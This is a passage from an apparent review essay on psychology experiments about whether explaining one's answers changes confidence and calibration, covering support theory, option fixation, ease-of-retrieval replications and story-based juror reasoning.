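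The most recent experiments come from education research, where teachers hope explaining will help students choose better answers. Clark, Rivers and Overono (2025), in *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students an introductory chapter on geology and then a 12-question test. Half of the students had to explain why they chose each answer. In the first experiment, with 79 students, those who explained got 64% right and the others got 55%. In the second, with 238 students, those who explained got 67% and the others 62%. Both differences were statistically significant.

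Clark and colleagues asked students to estimate their score on the whole test, once before it and once after, rather than their confidence in each answer. Calculated from the published averages, the explainers' estimates after the test were about 61% in the first experiment and 62% in the second, compared with 54% and 56% for the other students. The explainers' estimates were six or seven points higher, but their scores were also higher, by nine points in the first experiment and five in the second. Both groups slightly underestimated their scores. If explaining did raise confidence, most of the rise was justified by better scores. With about 40 students in each group, the difference in confidence in the first experiment could easily be due to chance.

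The students worked online, so another possible reason for the explainers' higher scores is that some of them looked up answers. Clark and colleagues removed students who admitted to looking things up, but others may not have admitted it. The explainers also had more opportunity, because they spent about 14 minutes on the second experiment's test and the others spent four.

Hardy and colleagues used the same chapter with students in a laboratory and asked for a confidence rating on every question. In their first experiment, 105 students answered eight questions, then later saw the same questions with their original answers and could change them. Half of the students had to explain their answers the second time. The two groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or confidence, either on these questions or on eight new ones about related ideas.

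In the experiment with 298 students, each student took a single 16-question test. The explainers averaged 3.10 on the five-point confidence scale and got 66.7% of the questions right, while the others averaged 3.09 and got 65.2% right. The confidence interval for the difference in confidence runs from −0.15 to 0.16 of a point, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation either way, judging by the published standard errors. An effect as large as those found for assigned possibilities would probably have shown up. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones equally well in the two groups, although the explainers took about three times as long.

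Explaining did make these students more optimistic about remembering what they had learned about geology. At the end of the test, the explainers rated their likelihood of remembering it at 2.48 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.10 for the other students. This did not happen in the smaller experiment. A teacher who asked students how well they had learned the chapter might therefore notice a rise in confidence that did not appear in their ratings of particular answers.

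Hardy and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which students were more confident about questions that gave them the option of justifying their answers. Students could choose to justify the answers they had good reasons for, so the result is weak evidence that explaining causes confidence.

### Comparing the experiments

The table lists the tests that measured confidence. An asterisk marks a change that the researchers' own analysis supported. The confidence figures for Clark and colleagues are estimates from the published averages.

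| Experiment | Task | What people wrote | When they rated confidence | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues, 1 | Two-option factual questions | All reasons for and against both options | After giving reasons and choosing | −2.3 points* | +4.0 points |
| Koriat and colleagues, 2 | Two-option factual questions | One supporting reason | After choosing and giving the reason | −0.6 points | −0.2 points |
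| Koriat and colleagues, 2 | Two-option factual questions | One contradicting reason | After choosing and giving the reason | −0.9 points | +1.5 points |
| Koriat and colleagues, 2 | Two-option factual questions | One reason of each kind | After choosing and giving the reasons | −0.9 points | +0.1 points |
| Wilson and LaFleur | Predicting one's own behaviour | Reasons why they would or would not do it | After analysing the reasons | About the same | Fell* |
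| Hoffmann and colleagues, 1 and 2 | Estimating an insect's toxicity | How someone else could reach the estimate | After estimating and explaining | About −0.2 standard deviations* | None detected |
| Wright and Wolff | Multiple-choice maths | Why answers might be right or wrong | On each question | Fell* | None detected |
| Clark and colleagues, 1 | Geology test | Why they chose each answer | Once, after the whole test | About +7 points | +9 points* |
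| Clark and colleagues, 2 | Geology test | Why they chose each answer | Once, after the whole test | About +6 points | +5 points* |
| Hardy and colleagues, 1 | Second attempt at geology questions | Why they chose each answer | After each explanation | −0.03 on a 5-point scale | None detected |
| Hardy and colleagues, 2 | Geology test | Why they chose each answer | After each explanation | Less than +0.01 on a 5-point scale | +1.5 points |

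Where people rated each answer separately, confidence rose only trivially, if at all. The increases in Clark and colleagues' experiments came with better scores. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that people talk themselves into their answers by explaining them, at least when they write one explanation in a few minutes for a researcher. The table does not cover people who defend a position for years or talk a decision over with others.

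### Why the results differ

Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already justify their answers silently. If so, this would explain both the null results in the geology tests and why giving supporting reasons changed nothing. Hardy and colleagues add that rating confidence can itself prompt people to look back over an answer. Both of their groups rated every answer, so the students who wrote nothing may have reflected almost as much as those who wrote explanations.

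If people already justify their answers silently, explaining might have its usual effect on confidence, but too early for the experiment to detect it. The insect experiments offer a rough test. In the first, more than half of the participants who never had to explain anything judged the insects mainly by their resemblance to earlier ones, which doesn't require any reasons. An explanation should have been as new to people judging this way as a story about a firefighter was to Anderson and colleagues' students. If new explanations of one's own answers raise confidence, it should have risen, but it fell. In the second experiment, most participants used a rule about the features, which is easier to put into words, and confidence fell by about as much. So silent justification could explain why confidence often stays level, but not why it sometimes falls. A proper test would need a comparison group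 with no time to think of reasons, which none of these experiments had.

Some prompts may lower confidence because people take them as a hint to be less sure. Someone asked thirty times to write down why the answer might be wrong could reasonably infer that the researcher thinks it often is. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suggested in *Categorical Confidence* that the few methods that had reduced overconfidence might work this way, by hinting at how people should change their ratings without giving them a better sense of how much they knew. Wright and Wolff's result fits this explanation well, because confidence fell without becoming more informative.

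Perceptronics gives two reasons to doubt that hints explain the whole effect. In earlier experiments, people had largely ignored much plainer messages, such as being told that others like them were overconfident or that they should feel free to answer .5 whenever they were guessing. And Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein got people to consider an alternative without hinting that they should doubt themselves. They showed some people a question with one possible answer and others the same question with a second possible answer added, which reduced overconfidence. The results for contradicting reasons in Oregon also fit the hint explanation poorly, because a hint to be less sure should mainly lower mean confidence, which fell by less than one point there.

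Differences between the prompts don't fully explain the results either. Hoffmann and colleagues never asked participants to argue against an estimate, yet confidence fell. They did tell participants that another person would use the explanation, and having an audience may make people more careful about what they claim. That could be a third source of doubt, besides the reasons people find and the hints they take.

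Whether people can still change their answer might also matter. A student who notices that their explanation is bad can only lower their confidence rating if the answer is fixed. If the student can still change it, the doubt may lead to a better answer, and confidence in the new answer need not be low. Several results follow this pattern. In the insect experiments, where people had already committed to an estimate, confidence fell without any gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose in Clark and colleagues' tests, where students could change their answers, and it seemed to rise in the first Oregon experiment when people listed reasons before choosing.

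In Clark and colleagues' study, the students who explained their answers mostly recalled changing answers "sometimes", but the researchers did not ask the other students, who may have changed theirs just as often. Hardy and colleagues recorded changes as they happened. In their experiment with 298 students, participants changed their selection on 17.5% of questions, and their last change was more than twice as likely to be from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Students who explained their answers were no more likely to make changes than the others.

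In the smaller experiment, students changed only 46 of 840 answers when they saw the questions again, so the explainers were mostly explaining answers they had already given and were keeping. Their average confidence fell from 3.35 on the first attempt to 3.16 on the second, while the other students' went from 3.21 to 3.23. The test of whether confidence changed differently in the two groups, which also included the later questions, just missed statistical significance (p = .07). The fall could be chance, but confidence also fell in the insect experiments, where people also explained a judgement they had already made.

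## Treating the answer as true and looking for support

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* proposes a theory of why explaining an assigned possibility raises people's confidence in it. Other psychologists have since applied similar ideas to answers that people choose themselves.

### Assuming the hypothesis

Asking a student to explain why taking risks might make a firefighter successful draws attention to that one hypothesis, which Koehler calls the focal hypothesis. The student temporarily assumes it is true and interprets everything else on that assumption.

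This changes how the student represents the problem. At first, risk-taking could have been linked to success, to failure or to neither. Once the student starts working out how it leads to success, they stop considering the other possibilities. The student may also weigh the evidence differently. Even with Hirt and Markman's evenly balanced case files, someone who assumes that boldness helps can treat the successful firefighter's risky choices as the important ones. The student's search for information changes too, bringing to mind daring rescues but perhaps not firefighters who died because they rushed into a building.

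The student found and interpreted the evidence while assuming the hypothesis was true, and never checked how well the alternatives fit. So if the experimenter then asks how likely the relationship is, the hypothesis seems to the student to fit the evidence well.

Hirt and Markman describe a simpler account that most psychologists preferred at the time. In this account, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples or arguments for it come to mind, and explaining an outcome leaves arguments for it fresh in memory. The two accounts mostly predict the same results. But if Koehler is right, any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they never write down an argument. That fits Carroll's election experiment, in which students who only imagined a Carter victory shifted as much as those who also explained it. It fits less well with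 the finding that the Indiana students' beliefs hardly moved when they explained why risk-taking and success might be unrelated. Perhaps assuming that two things are unrelated gives people nothing in particular to look for.

Koehler also suggests that people tend to stay with a hypothesis once they have adopted it, and that explaining a different outcome "breaks the inertia". Hirt and Markman investigated how this works. People who explain two outcomes might average them, become confused and choose the middle of the scale, or realise that the outcome is less predictable than they had thought and start considering outcomes they had not been asked to explain. All of these lead to much the same judgement if an event has only two possible outcomes, so Hirt and Markman used events with more than two. Explaining a second outcome removed the bias even when it was not the opposite of the first, and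 they concluded that people had considered further alternatives. Their third experiment showed that it matters how plausible the second outcome seems.

### The arithmetic of support

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a formula that shows how explaining one possibility can raise confidence and explaining its rival can bring it back down. In support theory, each hypothesis has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. For two hypotheses A and B, exactly one of which is true, confidence in A is:

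P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and for B. Only their ratio matters, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose someone wonders whether the Sabines lived in India or Rome, and India has a support of 3 and Rome a support of 2. Suppose also that explaining an answer doubles its support.

| | Support for India | Support for Rome | Confidence in India |
|---|---|---|---|
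| Before explaining | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| After explaining India | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| After explaining Rome as well | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Confidence in India rises by 15 points, to 75%, although the person may have learned nothing about the Sabines. It returns to 60% once the person has explained Rome in the same way, provided the second explanation is reasonably good. If that explanation raised the support for Rome from 2 to just 2.2, confidence in India would fall only to 73%. This may be why the plausibility of the second outcome mattered in Hirt and Markman's third experiment.

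The doubling is made up, and the example assumes that explaining India doesn't change the support for Rome, which may be too simple. In *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, people judged how likely a cyclist was to win a simulated race, and the support for one hypothesis depended on which alternative it was compared with.

When there are more than two possible answers, people also tend to underrate the alternatives as a group. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to more for all but seven participants. When judging psychology, people seem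 to lump the other three majors together as "not psychology" and give them less weight than they would get individually.

The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which seemed relevant to all four majors, than when it was French literature or physics. To explain this, Koehler and colleagues suggest that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the focal hypothesis has more support. They multiply the combined support of the alternatives by a factor w, where

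w = 1 − b × s(A)

and b is a positive constant. Suppose b is 0.1, the focal hypothesis has a support of 3, and three alternatives have a support of 1 each. Then w is 0.7, the alternatives together count for 2.1, and confidence is 59%. If explaining the focal hypothesis doubled its support to 6, w would fall to 0.4, the alternatives would count for only 1.2, and confidence would jump to 83%. Without the extra discounting it would rise only to 74%. Nobody in these experiments explained anything, so this is an extrapolation. But if it is right, explaining one hypothesis raises confidence twice over, because it also makes people less likely to think about the others one by one.

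### Explaining an answer before choosing it

In *Option Fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) argue that people do something like Koehler's explanation task every time they answer a quiz question. They call their theory the Assess-Search-Construct model. One of their questions illustrates how it works. If a driver causes an accident, which type of insurance covers the damage to the driver's own car, collision or liability? The right answer is collision.

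Suppose that a student doesn't know this. The student first judges how familiar each option feels in the context of the question, which takes only a moment and happens before any conscious recollection. If "liability" feels more familiar, the student provisionally assumes that it is correct and searches memory using "liability" and the key words of the question as cues, usually leaving out "collision". The student might recall that liability insurance pays out when a driver is at fault, and explain the answer by reasoning that the driver was at fault, so liability insurance pays. If the explanation seems complete and coherent enough, the student chooses liability. The student's confidence then depends on how acceptable the explanation seems and how easily the facts came to mind.

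The mistake is hard for the student to notice, because they have never asked why collision might be right. Sieck and colleagues call this "option fixation". It makes sense in everyday life, where there are often too many possible answers to compare, and the researchers think it reduces accuracy only slightly in quizzes. But it leads to overconfidence, because intuitive explanations tend to seem better than they are.

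If the model is right, people silently justify an answer as part of choosing it, as Koriat and colleagues suspected. In the Sabines example, someone who has picked India is already at 75% before the experimenter asks for a reason, while someone given a hypothesis by the experimenter is still at 60%. This would explain why confidence rose for assigned possibilities but stayed flat when people wrote supporting reasons for their own answers.

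Explaining the *rejected* option should also lower confidence. Contradicting reasons barely lowered it in Oregon, but Sieck and colleagues point out that people do not store what they know as lists of reasons for and against. They used a different method to get people to take the other option seriously.

### Judging each option on its own

In their first experiment, 184 undergraduates at Ohio State University answered 30 questions about personal finance, each with one right and one wrong option. Some answered the usual way, choosing an option and then giving a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Others chose an option and then saw the question again with one option at a time. Each time, they had to imagine that they had never seen the other option and give a probability from 0% to 100% that the one shown was true. Two more groups gave probabilities in these two ways without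 choosing first.

When people judge options separately, their two probabilities need not add up to 100%. Sieck and colleagues therefore divided the probability of the chosen option by the sum of the two, which is the support theory formula with probabilities in place of support. This can raise or lower confidence. If someone chooses liability and gives it 80% and collision 60%, their confidence falls to 57%. If they give 60% and 20%, it rises to 75%.

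Students who judged the options separately were less confident but not detectably less accurate. The published test statistics imply that both their mean confidence and their overconfidence were about seven points lower.

Sieck and colleagues also varied how tempting the wrong option was, using questions from a four-option quiz that 4,024 American high-school seniors had already answered. For half of each student's questions, the wrong option was the seniors' most common mistake, and for the other half it was the next most common. On an insurance question, for example, 35% of the seniors had chosen liability and 10.5% had chosen comprehensive. Among students who answered in the usual way, the more tempting option lowered accuracy by 0.68 standard deviations but confidence by only 0.15, so their confidence hardly reflected the strength of the option they had rejected. Among students who chose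 and then judged each option separately, it lowered accuracy by 0.66 and confidence by 0.67. This is some of the best evidence for option fixation, because students could clearly tell that the tempting options were more plausible once they had to look at them.

The model can also explain an older, odd finding that people who have to choose an option before giving a probability are less confident than people who only give probabilities. Sieck and colleagues suggest that being asked for a probability after choosing prompts people to search their memory again, and that this time they are more likely to consider the other option. Consistent with this, choosing first made little difference to people who had to consider both options anyway.

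The second experiment, with 141 students, added a group that had to explain both options. After choosing, these students saw each option alone, assumed it was true, typed an answer to the question "Why is this option true?" and estimated the option's probability. This applies Koehler's task to both options. Judging by the test statistics, they were seven to nine points less overconfident than students who answered in the usual way. On one of the two kinds of question, the group was underconfident.

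Sieck and colleagues conclude that writing the explanations reduced overconfidence further than judging the options separately did, but the evidence for this is thin. Accuracy was about five points lower in the group that judged options separately without explaining them than in the other groups. Sieck and colleagues attribute this to chance, but lower accuracy automatically increases overconfidence. Confidence was more sensitive to how tempting the wrong option was in the group that wrote explanations (a change of 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 without explanations and 0.03 in the usual method), but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

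The students also wouldn't have noticed any drop in their overconfidence, because they gave two separate probabilities and the researchers combined them afterwards. Someone who rates liability at 80% and collision at 60% might still say "80%" if a friend asked how sure they were. Sieck and colleagues suggest showing people their combined figures until they learn to produce them unaided, but did not test this.

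### Why ignoring an alternative leads to overconfidence

*Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* (McKenzie, 1997) used a simulation to show that ignoring the other option leads to overconfidence. The effects could have cancelled out, because someone who ignores the other option ignores the evidence against it as well as the evidence for it.

Suppose a person considers "Absinthe is a liqueur" on its own and is 70% confident in it. If the only other option is "Absinthe is a precious stone", 70% is the right figure only if the person would be 30% confident in that statement on its own. If every level of confidence in the second statement is equally likely, the right figure for "liqueur" averages about 62%, so someone who sticks to 70% is overconfident by about eight points on average.

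McKenzie ran this simulation for all 9,801 combinations of confidence from 1% to 99% in the two options. A judge who gave both options full weight was perfectly calibrated. A judge who ignored the alternative was 74.7% confident on average but could expect to be right 63% of the time, an overconfidence of about 12 points. Ignoring the alternative was enough to produce overconfidence, even though the judge weighed the evidence about the favoured option fairly.

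This differs from the bias that Koriat and colleagues proposed, in which people rely mainly on reasons for the chosen answer and reasons against the rejected one. If people neglect the alternative, making them look at it should fix the problem, but looking again shouldn't help if they already consider both options and twist the evidence in favour of one. The results for separate judgements support the neglect explanation, at least for quiz questions with two options.

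### Thinking of an answer and being given one

In 1994 Koehler compared people who came up with a hypothesis with people who judged the same hypothesis after someone else had come up with it. *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers* (Koehler and Harvey, 1997) summarises the experiments. Some people named the film they thought most likely to win the Oscar for Best Picture, and others judged that film's chances. The people who named the film were less confident in it than the people who judged it. On general-knowledge questions without answer options, the people who produced the answers were also less overconfident than those who judged them, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better.

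Koehler argues that people who think of an answer usually consider several others on the way, and still have these in mind when they rate their confidence. The observers see one film and think of the alternatives only as "some other film". Two further results support this. When everybody could see the full list of possible answers, people were instead more confident in their own choice than observers were. And when the people who had produced the answers did an unrelated task before rating them, they became about as confident as the observers, perhaps because they had forgotten the films they rejected.

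Koehler and Harvey tried to build on this by asking people in London to identify 60 countries from an outline of the border and facts such as population and literacy rate. Those who made the guesses were 38% confident on average and got 32% right. Observers who rated the same guesses were 50% confident. The guessers also had much better Brier scores (.115 compared with .208).

However, two attempts to change confidence by changing how many alternatives people had in mind failed. Observers who had to write down another possible country before rating the guess were 52% confident, no lower than the other observers. And guessers who rated their answers only after guessing all 60 countries were no more confident than those who rated each one immediately. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest effects. Koehler and Harvey also suggest that guessing more countries may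 have kept the rejected ones in mind. But writing down "Chad" as an alternative to someone else's "Niger" is much easier than explaining why the answer might be Chad, and perhaps only the explanation gives the alternative enough support to lower confidence.

The difference between guessers and observers also depended on the task. When people estimated the dates of historical events, guessers' confidence averaged 43% and observers' 47%, which was not a significant difference. When the task was to choose drug doses for simulated psychiatric patients, those choosing the doses were more confident than the observers. Koehler and Harvey think a second influence works in the opposite direction, because people choose the answer their own knowledge supports best, and an observer with different knowledge will often find it less convincing.

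A study of distraction fits Koehler's explanation better. In *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, people gave higher probabilities if they had divided their attention while learning the information, and the number of hypotheses they could think of accounted for the difference.

These findings may help explain why people so easily come to believe a possibility they have been assigned to explain. Like the observer, they have one hypothesis in view and no recent memory of rejecting others. But the findings apply less directly to the two-option questions used in most studies of people's own answers, because those questions show everyone the alternative.

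### Tricky questions and random error

Some psychologists doubt that people's search for support is biased. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that people are good judges of what they know, and that researchers make them look overconfident by asking tricky questions.

Suppose a German student who doesn't know which of two cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. In West Germany at the time, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. If the student has picked up this figure from experience, being about 91% confident is reasonable. But quiz writers tend to choose questions in which the obvious clue is misleading, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but almost everyone gets it wrong. People base their confidence on how well the clue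 works in general, so on these quizzes their confidence is higher than their accuracy.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. They drew the cities at random from all those in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On the general-knowledge questions the students were 66.7% confident and 52.9% correct, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the city questions they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct. When the researchers picked out 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, the students were overconfident on those too, so the subject matter was not responsible for the difference.

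Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, found the same pattern across many studies. In 35 sets of questions that researchers had sampled at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world, mean confidence was 73% and accuracy was 72%. In 95 sets chosen in other ways, mean confidence was also 73%, but accuracy was 64%.

Critics replied that the random sets were easier, and people are usually less overconfident on easy questions. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared selected and random sets on which people got about 65% right. Overconfidence was ten points in the selected sets and five in the random ones, so selection seems to increase overconfidence even when difficulty is matched, though it doesn't explain all of it.

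Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the rest to random error. Someone who knows they are guessing should always write .5, the bottom of the scale, but if their ratings are a little erratic, they might write .5 half the time and .6 the other half. Their mean confidence is then .55 and their accuracy .5, so they look overconfident by five points without having favoured either answer. On very easy questions, the same kind of error pushes ratings down from 1.0 and makes people look underconfident. In the random sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence rose by about six points for every ten-point drop in accuracy. After they corrected for two such artefacts, it rose by about two, which was not distinguishable from zero. In a later mathematical analysis, *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) concluded that almost any kind of judge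 will look more overconfident on harder questions, so this pattern reveals little about how people think.

These arguments undermine one common case for biased search, that people are overconfident and so must be looking only for support. They don't weaken the evidence from assigned possibilities, because neither trick questions nor random error can make the judgements of randomly assigned groups move in opposite directions.

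The results for option fixation are harder to settle, but they also hold up fairly well. All the students in Ohio answered the same 30 questions, so differences in how tricky the questions were can't explain why those who judged the options separately were less confident. Gigerenzer and colleagues can't easily explain it either, because in their theory people base both their choice and their confidence on the same clue. However, they limit the theory to immediate reactions, and typing an explanation is hardly immediate. Someone could argue that judging options separately changes the amount of random error, but Sieck and colleagues object that the error models gave no reason to expect this beforehand.

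The finance questions were not a random sample, however. The researchers paired the right answers with the most tempting wrong ones, and ignoring the other option does more harm when that option was chosen to be tempting. On a random sample of questions, the same students might have looked less overconfident to begin with and had less to gain from considering both options.

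## How easily an explanation comes and how well it fits together

Biased search raises confidence through the reasons people find and the ones they never look for. People may also judge an answer by how it felt to explain it. If a reason comes to mind at once and everything seems to fit, they may take that as a sign that the answer is true. Two people could then write the same explanation but end up with different confidence, because one wrote it quickly and the other struggled for ten minutes.

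Trusting a reason that comes to mind easily is often sensible, since someone who knows Roman history will think of the Sabine women sooner than someone who is guessing. But a reason can also come easily because it is vivid or because the person heard it yesterday, and neither makes it a better reason.

### Six examples or twelve

People who find something easy to argue for usually also find more arguments, so it is hard to tell whether the ease or the arguments made them confident. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) devised a task in which producing more examples is harder. Forty women at a German university each described six or twelve examples of their own behaviour, either all assertive or all unassertive. In pretests, most people could easily think of eight or nine examples but found it very hard to think of more than ten. The women then rated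 their assertiveness and their feelings of insecurity and anxiety on ten-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

Women who listed six examples of their assertive behaviour scored 6.3 for assertiveness, while those who listed twelve scored 5.2, even though they had produced more evidence of being assertive. Among women who listed unassertive behaviour, the scores were 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. Schwarz and colleagues think that the women who listed twelve assertive examples reasoned, in effect, that they could not be very assertive if examples were so hard to find.

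This pattern just missed statistical significance in the first experiment (p < .07), but it was significant in a second one with 158 trainee teachers. To check whether people asked for twelve examples had filled out their lists with weak ones, the researchers had two judges rate the last two examples from some of the lists. Those from the lists of twelve were at least as good as those from the lists of six.

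In the third experiment, 78 women did the task while listening to meditation music. The researchers told some that the music helped people recall the kind of behaviour they had to describe, and others that it helped people recall the opposite kind. A woman in the first group who easily found six examples could therefore think the music had made it easy, and a woman in the second group who struggled to find twelve could think the music had made it hard. The table gives the average self-ratings on a nine-point scale.

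| | 6 assertive examples | 12 assertive examples | 6 unassertive examples | 12 unassertive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music could not account for how the task felt | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Music could account for how the task felt | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

When the women could attribute the ease or difficulty to the music, the pattern reversed, and twelve examples had more influence than six. The women did the same recall task in both rows, so this reversal is the study's best evidence that the feeling itself matters. But each group had only nine or ten women.

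Listing examples of one's own assertiveness is much like writing supporting reasons for an answer. If the result also applies to such reasons, someone who immediately thinks of one good reason could end up more confident than someone who works out six.

### Trusting one's own thoughts

Tormala, Petty and Briñol (2002), in *Ease of Retrieval Effects in Persuasion*, suggested how the feeling of ease turns into confidence. In three studies, people read a persuasive message and came up with either a few or many thoughts for or against it. Among people led to think carefully, a few thoughts influenced opinions more than many did. A statistical analysis traced this difference to how confident people were in their thoughts. The researchers call this idea self-validation, meaning that people also judge how far to trust each thought they have.

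Tormala and colleagues proposed that people rely on ease more when they think hard, whereas most earlier researchers had assumed that people rely on it when they aren't thinking hard. Writing down one's reasons is a way of thinking hard, so asking for an explanation should remove the influence of ease if the earlier view is right, but could increase it if Tormala and colleagues are right.

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined the results of 263 studies and found some support for both views. The effect was smaller when researchers encouraged people to process information more deeply, but slightly larger when the topic mattered more to them personally.

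### Attempts to replicate the effect

Weingarten and Hutchinson combined the results of many studies. In conditions set up like the original experiment, the correlation between being asked for fewer examples and making a stronger judgement averaged .25. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and correcting for this reduced the figure to between .16 and .19. Where researchers had also asked participants how easy the task felt, the feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of the effect. The rest may arise because people who have to produce many examples also think of more examples of the opposite. Biased search could explain this, since it would be an effect of what came to mind.

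Even the corrected figure may be far too high. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blog post that reanalyses the same data, notes that the correction gave small studies as much weight as large ones. Six of the results came from one dissertation that divided 198 children into groups of seven to nine. Weighting studies by size lowers the estimate to .006, with a confidence interval from −.04 to .05. In a new set of 128 published studies, 83% of the tests were significant, but a statistical model suggests that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published all their results.

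Estimates like these depend on the method of correction, and Weingarten and Hutchinson's methods produced a different result. Two large replications of the assertiveness experiment are harder to dispute. Yeager and colleagues (2019) tested 1,325 people and Groncki and colleagues (2021) tested 659, and neither found a significant effect. Judging by the published test statistics, the differences were less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Groncki and colleagues also ran three studies of eyewitnesses and found that ease of recall had no detectable effect on the witnesses' confidence.

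Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found a similar result in a study of how people come to like or dislike something they have repeatedly seen alongside pleasant or unpleasant things. In two preregistered experiments with a total of 392 people, asking participants to recall few or many of those things changed how easy the task felt but not how much they liked the target. Participants who found recall easier did show stronger effects of the pairings. This pattern would be expected if people who remembered the pairings better found recall easier and were also more influenced by what they remembered.

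Ease may still matter when people judge their own memory. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) found that people who had recalled twelve childhood events rated their memory as worse than people who had recalled four did. Replication Index lists three studies by Echterhoff and Hirst (2006), which had a similar finding, among the few with strong evidence. Confidence in a quiz answer is partly a judgement about one's memory, so ease might still affect it. But an eyewitness's confidence is also partly a judgement about memory, and the effect did not appear there.

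### Evidence that makes a story

An explanation can also be convincing because its parts fit together. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied this in jurors, who hear a lot of evidence in whatever order the witnesses give it. For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), they asked people from jury pools to reach verdicts on their own. They proposed that jurors first turn the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that fits the story best.

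Suppose a man quarrels with another man in a bar, goes home, comes back with a knife and stabs him. A juror who thinks he returned for revenge has a story that fits murder. Another juror may think he had to go back for his coat and took the knife because he was afraid, which fits self-defence much better. Both jurors accept the same facts but give them different causes. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), Pennington and Hastie argue that in complex decisions generally, people build a causal summary of the evidence and rely on it rather than on the raw evidence. Hastie later applied the approach to civil cases in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*. People build such stories without being asked, so when jurors are confident in a verdict, they are confident in an answer they have already explained.

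In 1988 Pennington and Hastie published an experiment that tested whether coherence affects verdicts. To vary how easily mock jurors could build a story, they gave some of them one side's evidence in the order of the events and others the same evidence in a less helpful order. Jurors tended to favour the side whose evidence was presented as a story, and they were more confident in their verdicts. In a later experiment, the ease of building a story again affected verdicts, although jurors remembered the evidence equally well. The effect therefore did not come from making one side's facts easier to recall.

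The order of the evidence has no bearing on whether the defendant did it. If jurors given the same facts lean towards whichever side presents its evidence as a story, some of their confidence must come from the arrangement. Either side's story may reveal existing connections between the facts, so this doesn't justify favouring the side that happens to tell one.

The effect also depends on when people make their judgement. In two further experiments, some jurors gave a single judgement at the end and others gave one after each block of evidence. The story model described the first group well. The others adjusted their view a little with each block, as if adding up points. Someone who rates an answer after writing out an explanation resembles the jurors who judged at the end, because both can consider the whole account.

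*Juries and Stories* (2011), a post on OnFiction, a blog about the psychology of fiction, argues that stories work this way in everyday life too. The evidence from jurors is only indirect evidence about self-explanation, because the researchers chose the order of the facts. People who explain their own answers also choose which facts to include, and can make a story fit by leaving out the ones that don't.

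### The sense of understanding

When an explanation comes easily and fits together, people feel they understand. The philosopher J. D. Trout, in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), argues that this feeling is just a kind of confidence and a poor guide to truth. Alchemists presumably had it, and so did Galen when he traced melancholy to black bile. Trout thinks the feeling does harm because people who have it stop looking for other explanations.

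Trout traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had, and after three to six months 84% showed some bias of this kind. Explanations usually concern things that have already happened, so an explainer is in much the same position.

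Trout suggests demonstrating this by telling a colleague that, according to a famous experiment, a person is more likely to help someone in trouble when more people are present. The colleague will probably call this obvious and explain why. You then reveal that the experiment found the opposite.

Trout's evidence shows more clearly that the feeling is too strong than that it is uninformative. In one study he cites, people judged which causes of death were more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and between 85% and 90% of the time when they gave odds of at least 10,000 to 1. They were far too confident in both cases, which is very poor calibration, but the answers they were surer of were right more often, which shows some resolution.

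The historical examples have a similar weakness. Alchemy and black bile are famous because they were wrong. Trout acknowledges that Darwin found natural selection satisfying as an explanation and that the physicist Jean Perrin was just as impressed by the evidence for molecules. Testing whether the feeling is any guide to the truth would require knowing how often it comes with true explanations and how often with false ones, which can't be worked out from a list of striking cases of either kind.

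The best reply to Trout is that people find explanations satisfying partly because of features that can correlate with truth. Tešić and Hahn list several that make people believe an explanation more, including simplicity, breadth and consistency with existing knowledge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation". Tešić and Hahn borrow an example in which someone leaves cheese in the basement overnight and in the morning finds only crumbs and a small hole at the bottom of the wall, which a mouse would best explain.

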